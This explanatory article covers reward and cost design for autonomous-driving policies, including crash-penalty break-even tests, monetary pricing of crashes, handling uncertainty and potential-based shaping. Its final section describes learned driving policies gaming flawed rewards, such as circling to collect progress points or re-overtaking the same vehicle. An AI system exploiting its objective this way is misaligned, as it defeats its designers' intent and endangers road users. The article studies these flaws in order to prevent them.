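# Reward and cost design for safe autonomous driving under uncertainty

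## What does a driving policy optimise?

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. The vehicle's policy is the rule the software uses, many times a second, to choose a movement based on data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers used to write most of the policy by hand, but today it is usually a neural network, often with hand-written parts around it. Either way, the planner, or the process that trains the network, searches for whatever makes a numerical score large, so the score has to express what good driving is.

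A policy that optimised only for safety could leave the car parked, where it would almost never hurt anyone. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that risk rises as soon as a vehicle moves, but the objective must reward movement or the vehicle will never arrive.

### Rewards, returns and costs

Most of the research borrows its mathematics from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a policy improves by trial and error, for driving almost always in simulation. A drive becomes a series of time steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$: where every vehicle and pedestrian is, how fast each one is moving, what colour the lights are. The policy outputs an action $a_t$, and the world moves on to a new state, partly by chance:

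$$s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, train a simulated car whose action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle and brake together:

$$a_t = (a_{\text{steer}}, a_{\text{throttle}}) \in [-1,1]^2$$

The car's sensors never deliver the full state, only an observation $o_t$, so the policy is a probability for each action given everything observed so far:

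$$\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$$

After each action the policy receives a reward, a single number that depends on the situation and on what the car did:

$$r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$$

The return adds up the rewards of a whole drive:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.997, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as one received now. It is debatable whether a discount belongs in the objective. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat it as an aid to learning. Because a drive has a definite end, they add up the rewards without a discount when they examine what a reward function favours.

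Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G]$. Because $J$ is an average over everything that might happen on a drive, a rare disaster contributes only its probability times its penalty.

Engineers who build planners usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, where $C = -R$. Knox and colleagues compare the vocabularies of several fields and list RL's reward as "−1 × cost" in motion planning and control theory. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) describes a planner whose cost would be an ordinary driving reward if its sign were reversed. The cost has four parts: a collision indicator with weight 100, a penalty for passing too close to others with weight 10, and progress and discomfort terms with weight 1 each. The progress term is $-s/50$, where $s$ is metres travelled along the route, so every 50 metres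 lowers the cost by one point.

Planners and RL differ in when they maximise and over what stretch of road. A planner compares a handful of options while driving, whereas RL optimises beforehand over many simulated drives. The same weights can therefore produce different behaviour. In that planner, a collision weighs as much as five kilometres of progress. A plan that reaches only a few seconds ahead can't cover five kilometres, so progress never outweighs a collision within a single plan, but it could in a return summed over an hour's drive.

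### One reward, term by term

Li and colleagues train a driving policy in the MetaDrive simulator, on a multi-lane road with straights, curves and moderate traffic. The policy receives a small front-camera image and five numbers describing the car's own motion. Its reward at each step is the sum of four terms, $R = R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4$.

The first pays for distance:

$$R_1 = 1.0 \times (d_t - d_{t-1}) \times \mathbf{1}_{\text{pos}}$$

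where $d_t$ is the car's position along the lane and the last factor is 1 when the car is heading the right way and 0 otherwise. Over a drive these increments add up to the distance covered.

The second looks like payment for speed:

$$R_2 = 0.1 \times (v / v_{\max}) \times \mathbf{1}_{\text{pos}}, \qquad v_{\max} = 80 \text{ km/h}$$

$R_2$ is a weaker incentive to hurry than it seems. Speed added up over time is distance, so on a fixed route the undiscounted total of $R_2$ is nearly the same whether the car drives slowly or fast. The incentive to hurry comes mostly from outside the formula, through the discount, which makes later rewards worth less, and the limit of 6,000 simulator steps on each attempt.

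The third term charges for straying from the middle of the lane:

$$R_3 = -1.0 \times |y_t| / w_{\text{lane}}$$

with $y_t$ the sideways offset and $w_{\text{lane}}$ the width of the lane. A car a tenth of a lane off centre loses 0.1 per step, which cancels the speed bonus even at 80 km/h. Being in the middle of a lane is nobody's goal. It is a habit that usually goes with good driving, and Knox and colleagues class such terms as reward shaping, extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help. A car that moves over to give a cyclist room pays the charge too.

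The fourth term is given only at the end of an attempt. It is a bonus for finishing the route (the paper gives no figure), or −40 for a collision or leaving the road.

$R_1$, $R_2$ and the finishing bonus reward throughput, while safety depends on the two penalties of 40, with lane-centring helping indirectly. A crash incurs the same penalty at walking pace as at 80 km/h, whatever the car hits. If distance is measured in metres, that penalty equals the reward for 40 metres of progress, though a crash also ends the attempt and so prevents the car from earning more. The sum has no term for hard braking or the gap to the car in front, so a near miss is not penalised.

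Designers sometimes leave terms out of a reward deliberately. The documentation of highway-env, a simpler simulator, describes a reward with only a speed term and a collision term. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that the policy should learn a safe following distance without a separate term for it, because the car ahead might brake at any time and a policy that follows too closely will crash. This works only if cars in the simulation brake unexpectedly and the collision penalty is large enough.

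The MetaDrive results show that a policy's return can be only loosely related to what a passenger would care about. The full system of Li and colleagues finished 49% of its drives, with a mean return of 217.2. A version that used only the camera image finished 17%, with a mean return of 176.5. The full system's success rate was nearly three times as high, but its mean return was only 23% higher, most likely because a drive that ends in a crash near the finish has already received nearly all of its distance reward.

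### What the designer chooses

Anyone writing an objective for a driving policy has to decide which outcomes to count, how much weight to give each one, how to combine them, and what ends an episode (one simulated drive, from start to stop).

Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome that might count: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on the world outside. Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms they found in published rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and note that many papers leave out comfort. A policy isn't directly rewarded for outcomes its objective omits. Even an outcome that everyone would include is hard to measure. If progress is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi service that drops every passenger off halfway has the same expected progress as one that completes half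 its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would rather ride with the second, as most people surely would.

Weights are harder to choose, since there is no obvious way to compare a jolt with a minute's delay. In practice people tune them by hand. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the trained policy drove acceptably. The weight on a crash matters most and has its own section.

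Adding the terms up is the common way to combine them, but a designer can also multiply. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, score each candidate path (or trajectory) for the next few seconds as

$$S = S_{\text{coll}} \cdot S_{\text{driv}} \cdot S_{\text{dir}} \cdot G_{\text{prog}} \cdot \frac{5\,S_{\text{prog}} + 7\,S_{\text{ttc}} + 2\,S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

and take the cost to be $-S$. Every factor lies between 0 and 1. The first three cover collisions, staying on drivable ground and driving in the right direction; if any of them is zero the whole score is zero, and no amount of comfort can buy it back. The fraction at the end is a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. Take a brisk candidate with full marks for progress and comfort that would hit something in 1.5 seconds if it held its speed, half of the three-second window the formula considers.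 It averages 0.75. A candidate with half the progress and no predicted collision averages 0.82 and wins.

In this formula, $G_{\text{prog}}$ penalises standing still, so a candidate that makes no progress scores zero, the same as one that spends the whole time off the road. $S_{\text{coll}}$ never falls below 0.5 for a static obstacle, so a candidate that hits one can keep half its score. This design therefore needs something other than the score to trigger emergency stops.

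Designers can also rank the outcomes strictly, or turn safety into a limit that the policy must respect while it maximises the rest.

The conditions that end an episode affect what a policy learns. Under Li and colleagues' reward, a car that is stuck behind an obstacle and a fifth of a lane off centre loses 0.2 per step. After 200 steps, ignoring the discount, it has lost as much as it would have in a crash. If a crash ends the episode, crashing early loses less reward than staying stuck much longer. The highway-env documentation gives this as its reason for forbidding negative rewards. Published work is often vague about such details. Of ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, one fully described its reward, discount, ending conditions and length of time step.

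### What the car does not know

The discussion so far could apply to a car with perfect information. Real driving involves at least three kinds of uncertainty, which call for different responses.

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance in how others behave. The driver in the next lane may not yet have decided whether to brake for an amber light. A planner can only allow for the different possible outcomes. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), for instance, describes a planner that represents other road users by several possible future trajectories and evaluates its own manoeuvres against them.

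Some of the uncertainty is about facts that are already settled but hidden from the car, such as whether a pedestrian is standing behind a parked van. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models that situation with a variable that is 1 if the pedestrian exists and 0 if not, along with the pedestrian's unknown position, speed and temperament. In an example from *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026), a car approaching a junction has to work out from sound whether an ambulance is near, and from camera images what colour the light is. Slowing down or edging forward can settle such questions, but the car makes less progress.

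The last kind comes from situations that were absent from the policy's training. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of animals crossing the road, which training data under-represent. A deer may be in plain view of every sensor, but the policy has not learned how to respond to it.

The literature normally divides uncertainty into aleatoric, meaning randomness that more training cannot remove, and epistemic, meaning gaps in knowledge that more training can fill. Sensor noise and blocked views are usually classed as aleatoric, as in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026). For a car on the road, it helps to separate them from chance, because another look can reveal what a blocked view hides but cannot reveal a decision nobody has made. The distinction is blurry, since another driver's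 intention is hidden if the driver has formed it and a matter of chance if not, and the car cannot tell which from outside.

Hidden information is what makes driving "partially observed", and the standard model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds observations to the states, actions and rewards above. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) writes the observation as

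$$o_t = M_t \odot s_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $M_t$ is a mask of zeros and ones that blanks out parts of the state, such as a vehicle beyond sensor range, and $\epsilon_t$ is sensor noise. One snapshot is therefore a poor basis for action. A cyclist who vanished behind a bus two seconds ago is still there, and only a policy with some memory can allow for that. Li and colleagues' network carries a running summary of past observations for this purpose.

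Expected return can account for chance and hidden facts if the simulation contains them in realistic proportions. It does not account for what the simulation leaves out. If a mattress on the carriageway never appears in training, it contributes nothing to $J(\pi)$, however large the crash penalty is.

### Where the objective enters a real system

Developers use objectives at several points, most visibly to score candidate trajectories on the road. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes how the software at Aurora, a self-driving truck company, proposes many possible behaviours, ranks them, starts on the best one and repeats the process many times a second. Aurora learns most of that ranking from expert human driving and adds fixed rules for rare cases such as wrong-way traffic. *Technical Speaking* (Hu, 2025) describes a similar ranker at Motional, a robotaxi developer, that weighs safety,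 comfort and human-likeness. Progress is not listed separately, but human-likeness presumably includes it.

Objectives also shape the policy earlier, during RL training in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the driving model this way, with "rewards or penalties based on its actions", but does not specify the reward terms or their weights. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that in a replay of recorded traffic, the other vehicles do not react to the car, so the policy cannot learn the consequences of its actions.

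A third route is to train a network to copy human drivers, which needs no hand-written reward, and then refine it with RL. Copying alone falls short because small errors carry the car into situations that the human drivers never got into, and because dangerous events are rare in the recordings (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*). The RL stage can use little data. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) reports a run on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, with 21,826 frames for imitation and 1,512 for RL. On half of the RL frames, the imitating model had collided, left the drivable area or stalled. The reward was the benchmark's score, so the benchmark's designers had in effect designed the RL objective too.

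Driving systems often check trajectories for safety separately from the objective. Waymo runs a separate onboard check on every trajectory that its driving model proposes. Le Large and colleagues' system combines two planners and, before scoring, discards any candidate trajectory for which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. If no candidate remains, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as either planner would brake on its own. Over 1,118 simulated scenarios, the combined system had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone.

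## How heavily must a crash be penalised?

Whether a crash penalty of 10 is large depends on how it compares with everything else the car can gain or lose, because multiplying every reward and penalty by a thousand leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues devised two tests that make this comparison. Both need only the reward formula and some assumptions about a typical drive, so a designer can run them before training.

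### Crashing compared with staying parked

The first test compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would choose the second, so a sound objective should satisfy

$$G(\text{crash}) < G(\text{parked})$$

The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used city-driving simulator, fails this test. It gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for its speed, and loses 2 for ending up in the wrong lane and 0.00002 for the crash damage. Its return is 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

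This test catches only gross errors, because it assumes that the crash is certain. The second test finds how likely a crash must be before parking becomes the better choice. It adds a third drive, one that reaches the destination, and lets $p$ be the probability of that success. Driving and parking are worth the same when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with invented returns of −10 for a crash, −5 for parking and 10 for success. The solution is $p = 0.25$, so under this objective driving beats parking if the car succeeds more than once for every three crashes.

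A probability per trip is hard to compare with human driving, so they convert it into distance. At the break-even point there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for each crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a route. If a route is $L$ kilometres long, the car drives

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

kilometres per crash. This distance is the objective's indifference point. With the invented returns and a 1 km route, it is 0.83 km.

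### From a crash rate to a penalty

For a simple objective, the length of the route drops out. Suppose the car earns $r$ per kilometre, loses $C$ in a crash and gets nothing for staying parked. Then $G(\text{success}) = rL$ and $G(\text{crash}) = rL/2 - C$, and the break-even condition becomes

$$0 = p\,rL + (1-p)\left(\frac{rL}{2} - C\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C}{rL} - \frac{1}{2}$$

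Putting this into the formula for $D$ cancels the halves and leaves

$$D = \frac{C}{r}$$

A car that crashes every $D$ kilometres earns a reward of $rD$ between crashes and loses $C$ at each one, so its net reward is zero when $rD = C$.

With a reward of +1 per kilometre and a crash penalty of 10, the indifference point is one crash every 10 km, so a policy that crashed every 11 km would score higher than a parked car. The distances calculated earlier for the planner cost (5 km) and for the distance and crash terms of the MetaDrive reward (40 metres) are also indifference points.

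The rule also connects the two tests. A car that crashes halfway through every trip drives $L/2$ kilometres per crash, so this kind of objective fails the first test whenever $C/r$ is less than $L/2$. A penalty of 10 passes on a 15 km route but fails on a 25 km route, so passing on a short route is little evidence that the objective would pass on a longer one.

To find the penalty that human driving would require, we need human crash rates. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) estimates them for the United States in 2014 and 2015. It divides the number of drivers in police-reported crashes, from a national sample, by the distance that drivers reported in a national survey. The youngest drivers, aged 16 and 17, had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. Drivers in their fifties had one every 511,000 km,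 and drivers in their sixties had the lowest rate, one every 668,000 km. (Knox and colleagues are slightly off in giving 50 to 60 as the safest ages.)

If the reward is one point per kilometre, the crash penalty has to be about 112,000 points for the objective to break even at a 16-year-old driver's crash rate, and about 668,000 points at the safest age group's rate.

Knox and colleagues add a much rougher benchmark, the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. They multiply the teenage crash rate by 37, an estimate of the increase in risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, and get about one crash every 3,000 km. They treat these figures as loose bounds on the risk American society accepts, since it lets sober 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving.

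### Where published rewards break even

Knox and colleagues could apply the first test to nine reward functions published between 2017 and 2020. Seven of them, shown in the table, gave the halfway crash a higher return than the parked car. The third column applies the $C/r$ rule to their figures to give the distance of good driving needed to make up for everything the car loses in the crash.

| Driving task | Points lost in the crash | Driving that earns them back | Return, crash halfway | Return, parked |
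|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 2 | 2 m | 501 | 0 |
| City driving, 2018 | 1,100 | 31 m | 16,900 | 0 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 0 | 0 m | 532,980 | 0 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 11 | 1 m | 602 | −50 |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 7 m | about 670 | 0 |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 111 m | 175 | −3,711 |
| City driving, end-to-end network, 2020 | 1 | 0.8 m | 599 | 25 |

The racing game should carry little weight, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. The verdicts on the other six are clear by a wide margin. Most routes are assumed to be 1 km long, but halving every route would not change any of the seven verdicts. In the 2020 system with a motion planner, a car that stands still until time runs out scores −3,711, mainly because it never reaches its desired speed, and almost any other behaviour scores higher.

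Two rewards passed the first test, and the second test shows how little that means. The stricter of the two comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It has no positive terms. The car loses 0.1 for every tenth of a second on the road, another 0.1 whenever it accelerates or brakes, and $1000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$ if it hits something at $v$ metres per second. An average successful drive covers 40 metres in 29.6 seconds and returns −31.4. A car that stands still until the two-minute limit loses 120. A crash halfway, at the average speed of 1.35 m/s, returns about −2,342. The break-even probability is then

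$$p = \frac{-120 + 2342}{-31.4 + 2342} \approx 0.962$$

(Knox and colleagues report −515.71 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but their $p$ matches the figure used here.) That is 25 successes for each crash, but each success is only 40 metres long, so the indifference point is 1.02 km. For the other reward that passed, from a 2018 paper on junctions with blocked views, the indifference point is 0.11 km.

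So none of the nine rewards required a policy to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Knox and colleagues say that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still satisfy the strictest reward. Using the crash rates above, the figure is nearer 3,000. The comparison makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are, because the police never hear about many minor bumps, whereas a simulator records every contact. But unreported bumps can hardly explain a factor of thousands.

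A bigger weakness of the test is that its result depends on how staying parked is scored. Every outcome under the LeTS-Drive reward is negative, so if never sending the car out scored zero, no drive would be worth making, however safe. Knox and colleagues get a sensible answer because they keep applying the time penalty while the car is parked. An indifference point therefore reflects the penalty for waiting as well as the crash penalty.

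All nine rewards date from before 2021, so a newer one is worth testing. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) train policies with +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This reward passes the first test because −1 is less than 0. The second test gives $p = 0.5$, or one crash for every success.

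*Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives +0.5 for reaching the goal and −3.5 for a collision, so seven successes offset one crash. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives +100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, so one success offsets two crashes. Both rewards have further terms that would shift these ratios. Still, seven successes per crash would match the crash rate of a sober 16-year-old driver only if each trip were about 15,000 km long.

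### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

If penalties are thousands of times too low, the obvious remedy is to raise them. The usual objection is that the policy would then learn never to move the car.

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) describes training a simulated car to merge and to make turns across traffic. The car earned between 10 and 60 points for completing the manoeuvre, depending on how long it took, and lost 50 for a collision. With a penalty of 1,000 instead, the policies became overly cautious and often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

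The break-even calculation explains at least part of this. Under that reward, a manoeuvre that takes five seconds earns about 28 points. If staying put earns nothing, attempting the manoeuvre breaks even at fewer than two successes per crash when the penalty is 50, and at about 35 when it is 1,000. A policy that still crashes once in twenty attempts should therefore stay put under the larger penalty. Knox and colleagues also note that such a policy may have correctly learned that it is not yet safe enough to drive. But a policy that never moves gathers no experience, so it never becomes safe enough.

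*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a related problem early in training. An untrained policy may hit things much more often than it reaches its goal. The value function then underestimates the return still to come, and training makes the actions that preceded the crashes, including accelerating, less likely.

One way to limit the pessimism is to remove crashed cars from the simulation without a penalty, so that they lose only the chance of reaching the goal. But if reaching the goal is the only reward, a crashed car and a parked car both receive zero, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

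Knox and colleagues propose a better approach, in which the designer sets the true crash penalty at the level real driving requires, starts training with a much smaller one, and raises the training penalty as the policy improves. A small penalty is enough to deter an unskilled policy from crashing without teaching it to stay still, and a more skilled policy can tolerate a larger one. Because the reduction is temporary, the final policy must still do well under the true objective. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive.

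In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach for vehicles that drive on tracks and rough ground. In their simulator, the penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving start low and rise linearly over the first 2% of training. They say this is to keep the policy from learning to stand still, which may look like the safest option. The trained policy then drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a test track, at up to 33.6 km/h, without human intervention.

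The team also ended any simulated drive in which the car stood still, so it is unclear how much the rising penalties contributed to the result. The result does show that a policy trained this way can move, but 17.3 km is far too short a distance to reveal a crash rate anywhere near a human driver's. *CORAL* (2026) similarly phases in a red-light penalty, starting in the second stage of training.

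A very large penalty can be hard to learn from even if it is raised slowly, because training samples hardly any crashes once the policy approaches human safety. Hu and colleagues simulated about 4 million kilometres, in which a policy as safe as a driver in their fifties would crash about eight times. That is too few crashes to tell a slightly better policy from a slightly worse one. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1.6 billion kilometres in a single training run, enough for about 3,100 such crashes. A penalty of half a million is only useful if the simulation is large enough, or contains enough dangerous situations, for the policy to learn from it.

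### When a small penalty is enough

A second objection is that the tests compare driving with not driving, when a car on the road mostly chooses between different ways of driving. Under all nine surveyed rewards, a completed drive returns more than a crash. If the car can avoid a collision by braking gently and then carry on, the policy with the highest return will brake, even if the crash penalty is tiny.

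A car whose drive ends in a crash also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. In the end-to-end system from the table, the penalty is only 1 point, but good driving earns a point every tenth of a second, so a car that crashes a minute before its destination misses out on 600 points. Some designers deliberately end the drive after a crash. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) gives each simulated car a collision weight between 0 and 1, and ends the drive after a collision if the weight is at least 0.5. Sisask's reason is that a real drive also ends when the car crashes.

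The experiments support this objection up to a point. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward that breaks even at one crash per success, but their policies crashed far less often than that. In tests with traffic replayed from recorded human driving, the policy trained on the reward alone collided in 2.1% of scenarios. Keeping the same reward but also training the policy to stay close to human driving, using three hours of data, cut this to 0.6%.

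Rewards modelled on Gigaflow, the simulator of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, have collision weights of at most 1 in Sisask's version and at most 3 in *Pictura* (2026). Yet Gigaflow's own policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents in simulation, so an indifference point does not predict how often the trained policy will crash.

The crash rate also depends on the surrounding traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a simple reward, covering only goals, collisions and leaving the road, with one that adds terms such as comfort and lane-keeping. Policies trained with either reward rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves, but they caused them more often in traffic that followed a standard rule-based driver model.

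The low percentages can mislead, however, because each scenario is so short. Cornelisse and colleagues' scenarios come from nine-second recordings, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the distance in benchmark scenarios of this kind at under 100 metres. On that basis, 2.1% means at least one at-fault collision every 5 km, and 0.6% means at least one every 17 km. Many of the collisions were slight, and there would be fewer in real traffic because other drivers, unlike the replayed vehicles, react to the car. Even so, these policies crash far more often than once every 112,000 km. The experiment kept the penalty at 1 throughout, so it did not test whether a larger one would have helped.

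The objection is strongest when the safe option loses little reward. For example, a car stuck behind a parked lorry can pull out now, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, or wait 20 seconds for a clear gap. With a reward of +1 per kilometre, a crash penalty of 10 and no discounting of future rewards, waiting loses no reward, so the best policy is to wait.

The size of the crash penalty starts to matter once the reward also deducts points for time. At 0.001 points per second, a 20-second wait loses 0.02 points. If 5 km of the route remain, a crash would lose 15 points in all, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash loses 0.015 points on average. This is less than the loss from waiting, so the best policy is to pull out. With a crash penalty of 100,000 points, the same risk loses about 100 points on average, and the best policy is to wait.

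The size of the crash penalty matters most when every option carries some risk. In heavy rain, slowing down may reduce the danger without removing it, which leaves the choice of whether to travel at all. Knox and colleagues point out that people sometimes stay at home in such weather. If an objective gives driving with a crash every 10 km the same score as not driving, a policy that maximises it will set off in almost any storm.

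### Pricing a crash in money

Even if penalties should be much larger, the designer still has to choose a number. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The return of a drive would be the change in expected net profit, added up over everyone the drive affects. Fuel and repairs already have prices. For other outcomes, the designer would estimate what people are willing to pay for them.

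Death is the hardest outcome to price, but governments already do so using the value of a statistical life. This is the total amount people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. That is the current US figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department updates the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. The 2020 figure, which Knox and colleagues cite, was $11.6 million.

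The $C/r$ rule shows roughly what this would mean for a car. In the AAA Foundation's data, about 1 in 250 police-reported crashes involving drivers in their fifties was fatal. Counting one death per fatal crash, the average crash costs about $56,000 in lives alone. Suppose a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passenger and the operator after expenses. The objective then breaks even at one crash every 56,000 km without any weight tuning, which is some 55,000 times stricter than LeTS-Drive.

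That distance is still only half what a sober 16-year-old drives per crash. Including injuries and repairs would raise the penalty, and more than a quarter of the crashes in that age group injured someone. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives a method for valuing injury prevention on a comparable basis. But the result also depends on the illustrative value of $1 per kilometre. If the trip is worth $3 per kilometre, the objective breaks even at three times as many crashes. A money objective therefore makes the assumptions easier to debate but doesn't guarantee human-level safety.

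A single sum does not account for who bears the risk. The passenger gains from a faster trip, while much of the danger may fall on a cyclist who gains nothing from it. In the sum, a dollar of time saved for the passenger cancels a dollar of risk to the cyclist. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the weight given to each group will vary between manufacturers and places, and a price for small risks does not determine what those weights should be.

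Severity is another difficulty, because most of the rewards above give a scraped bumper the same penalty as a death. Abouelazm and colleagues found that some published rewards scale the penalty with damage or impact speed, but the formulas differ widely. Sisask multiplies the collision weight by $1 + 0.1v$, which penalises a crash at 50 km/h about twice as heavily as a bump at walking pace. The LeTS-Drive formula penalises the faster crash about 80 times as heavily.

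Policies can differ in how badly they crash as well as how often. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, 23.3% of the collisions caused by the policy trained on reward alone changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. For the policy also trained on human driving data, the share was 2.0%. Their reward subtracts 1 point for every collision, so it doesn't account for this drop in severity. An objective measured in money could, if the simulator could predict the injuries from each impact.

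The consequences of breaking the law are even harder to express in a single unit. They can include fines, lost time or even prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to combine them. Breaking the law also burdens other people, including the police and courts. If the reward counted a fine as the only legal consequence, the best policy would run a red light whenever the time saved was worth more than the expected fine and the added risk of a crash.

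## Which reward formulas can a policy exploit?

Even with a well-chosen crash penalty, a reward can favour behaviour that its designer did not want. Knox and colleagues illustrate a common case, in which a car rewarded for progress learns to drive in circles, collecting the same points on every lap without arriving. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term Knox and colleagues dislike because it implicitly blames the policy for correctly maximising a flawed formula.

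### Paying for means instead of ends

Many loopholes come from reward shaping, which rewards a way of driving instead of a result. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers they surveyed used reward shaping, and that another two arguably did. The shaping terms rewarded cars for passing other vehicles, keeping their distance, staying in the same lane or steering straight ahead. Each of these can be bad driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

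Reward terms that measure real outcomes also conflict with one another, but those conflicts are less worrying. Fuel costs money, so a policy that drives a little slower to save fuel may be making a good trade if the weights are right. But a policy that slows down to stay in the exact middle of its lane has got worse.

Eight of the 13 shaped rewards came from the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight papers separated its shaping terms from the reward for its actual objective, and only two acknowledged shaping. One of those two, on a racing game, reported that its cars could not take the best line through a bend because the reward encouraged them to drive towards the centre of the track.

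Policies can also exploit progress terms. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a car rewarded for speed or distance travelled earns that reward even while driving away from its destination. Some designers instead reward reducing the straight-line distance to the destination, but the right route may increase that distance for a while. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring distance along the route. They also found rewards for overtaking. In principle, a car could collect such a reward repeatedly by dropping back and passing the same lorry again.

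### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating such loopholes. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

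where $\gamma$ is the discount from the return. If the potential is the distance covered along the route, a car gains points by moving forward and loses them again by going back, so driving in circles earns nothing overall.

The general proof adds up the extra reward over a drive of $T$ steps. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

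$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In potential-based shaping, the intermediate potentials cancel over a drive, leaving only those of the starting and final states. The policy can't affect the starting state. If the final potential is always zero, the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the designer knows nothing about how the world responds to the car's actions, potential-based shaping is the only form guaranteed not to change which policy is best.

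The condition on the final potential applies even when the simulator cuts a drive off at a time limit, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the potential is metres covered and the car crashes after 500 metres. To satisfy the condition, the reward must subtract all 500 points at the moment of the crash. It must also subtract the distance points of a car that arrives safely, so the finishing bonus and crash penalty determine which drive scores higher. Most of the rewards in the previous section's table let the car keep its distance points, which is why a car that crashed halfway could still earn hundreds of points.

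The MetaDrive reward described earlier breaks the potential form differently, by deducting nothing while the car faces the wrong way. In theory, a car could drive 100 metres forward, turn round, drive back without losing the reward it had earned, and start again.

A lane-centring reward can also be potential-based. If the potential falls with distance from the centre of the lane, a car that moves over to pass a cyclist loses points once, as it moves out, and gets them back when it returns. The usual lane-centring reward deducts points at every step until the car returns.

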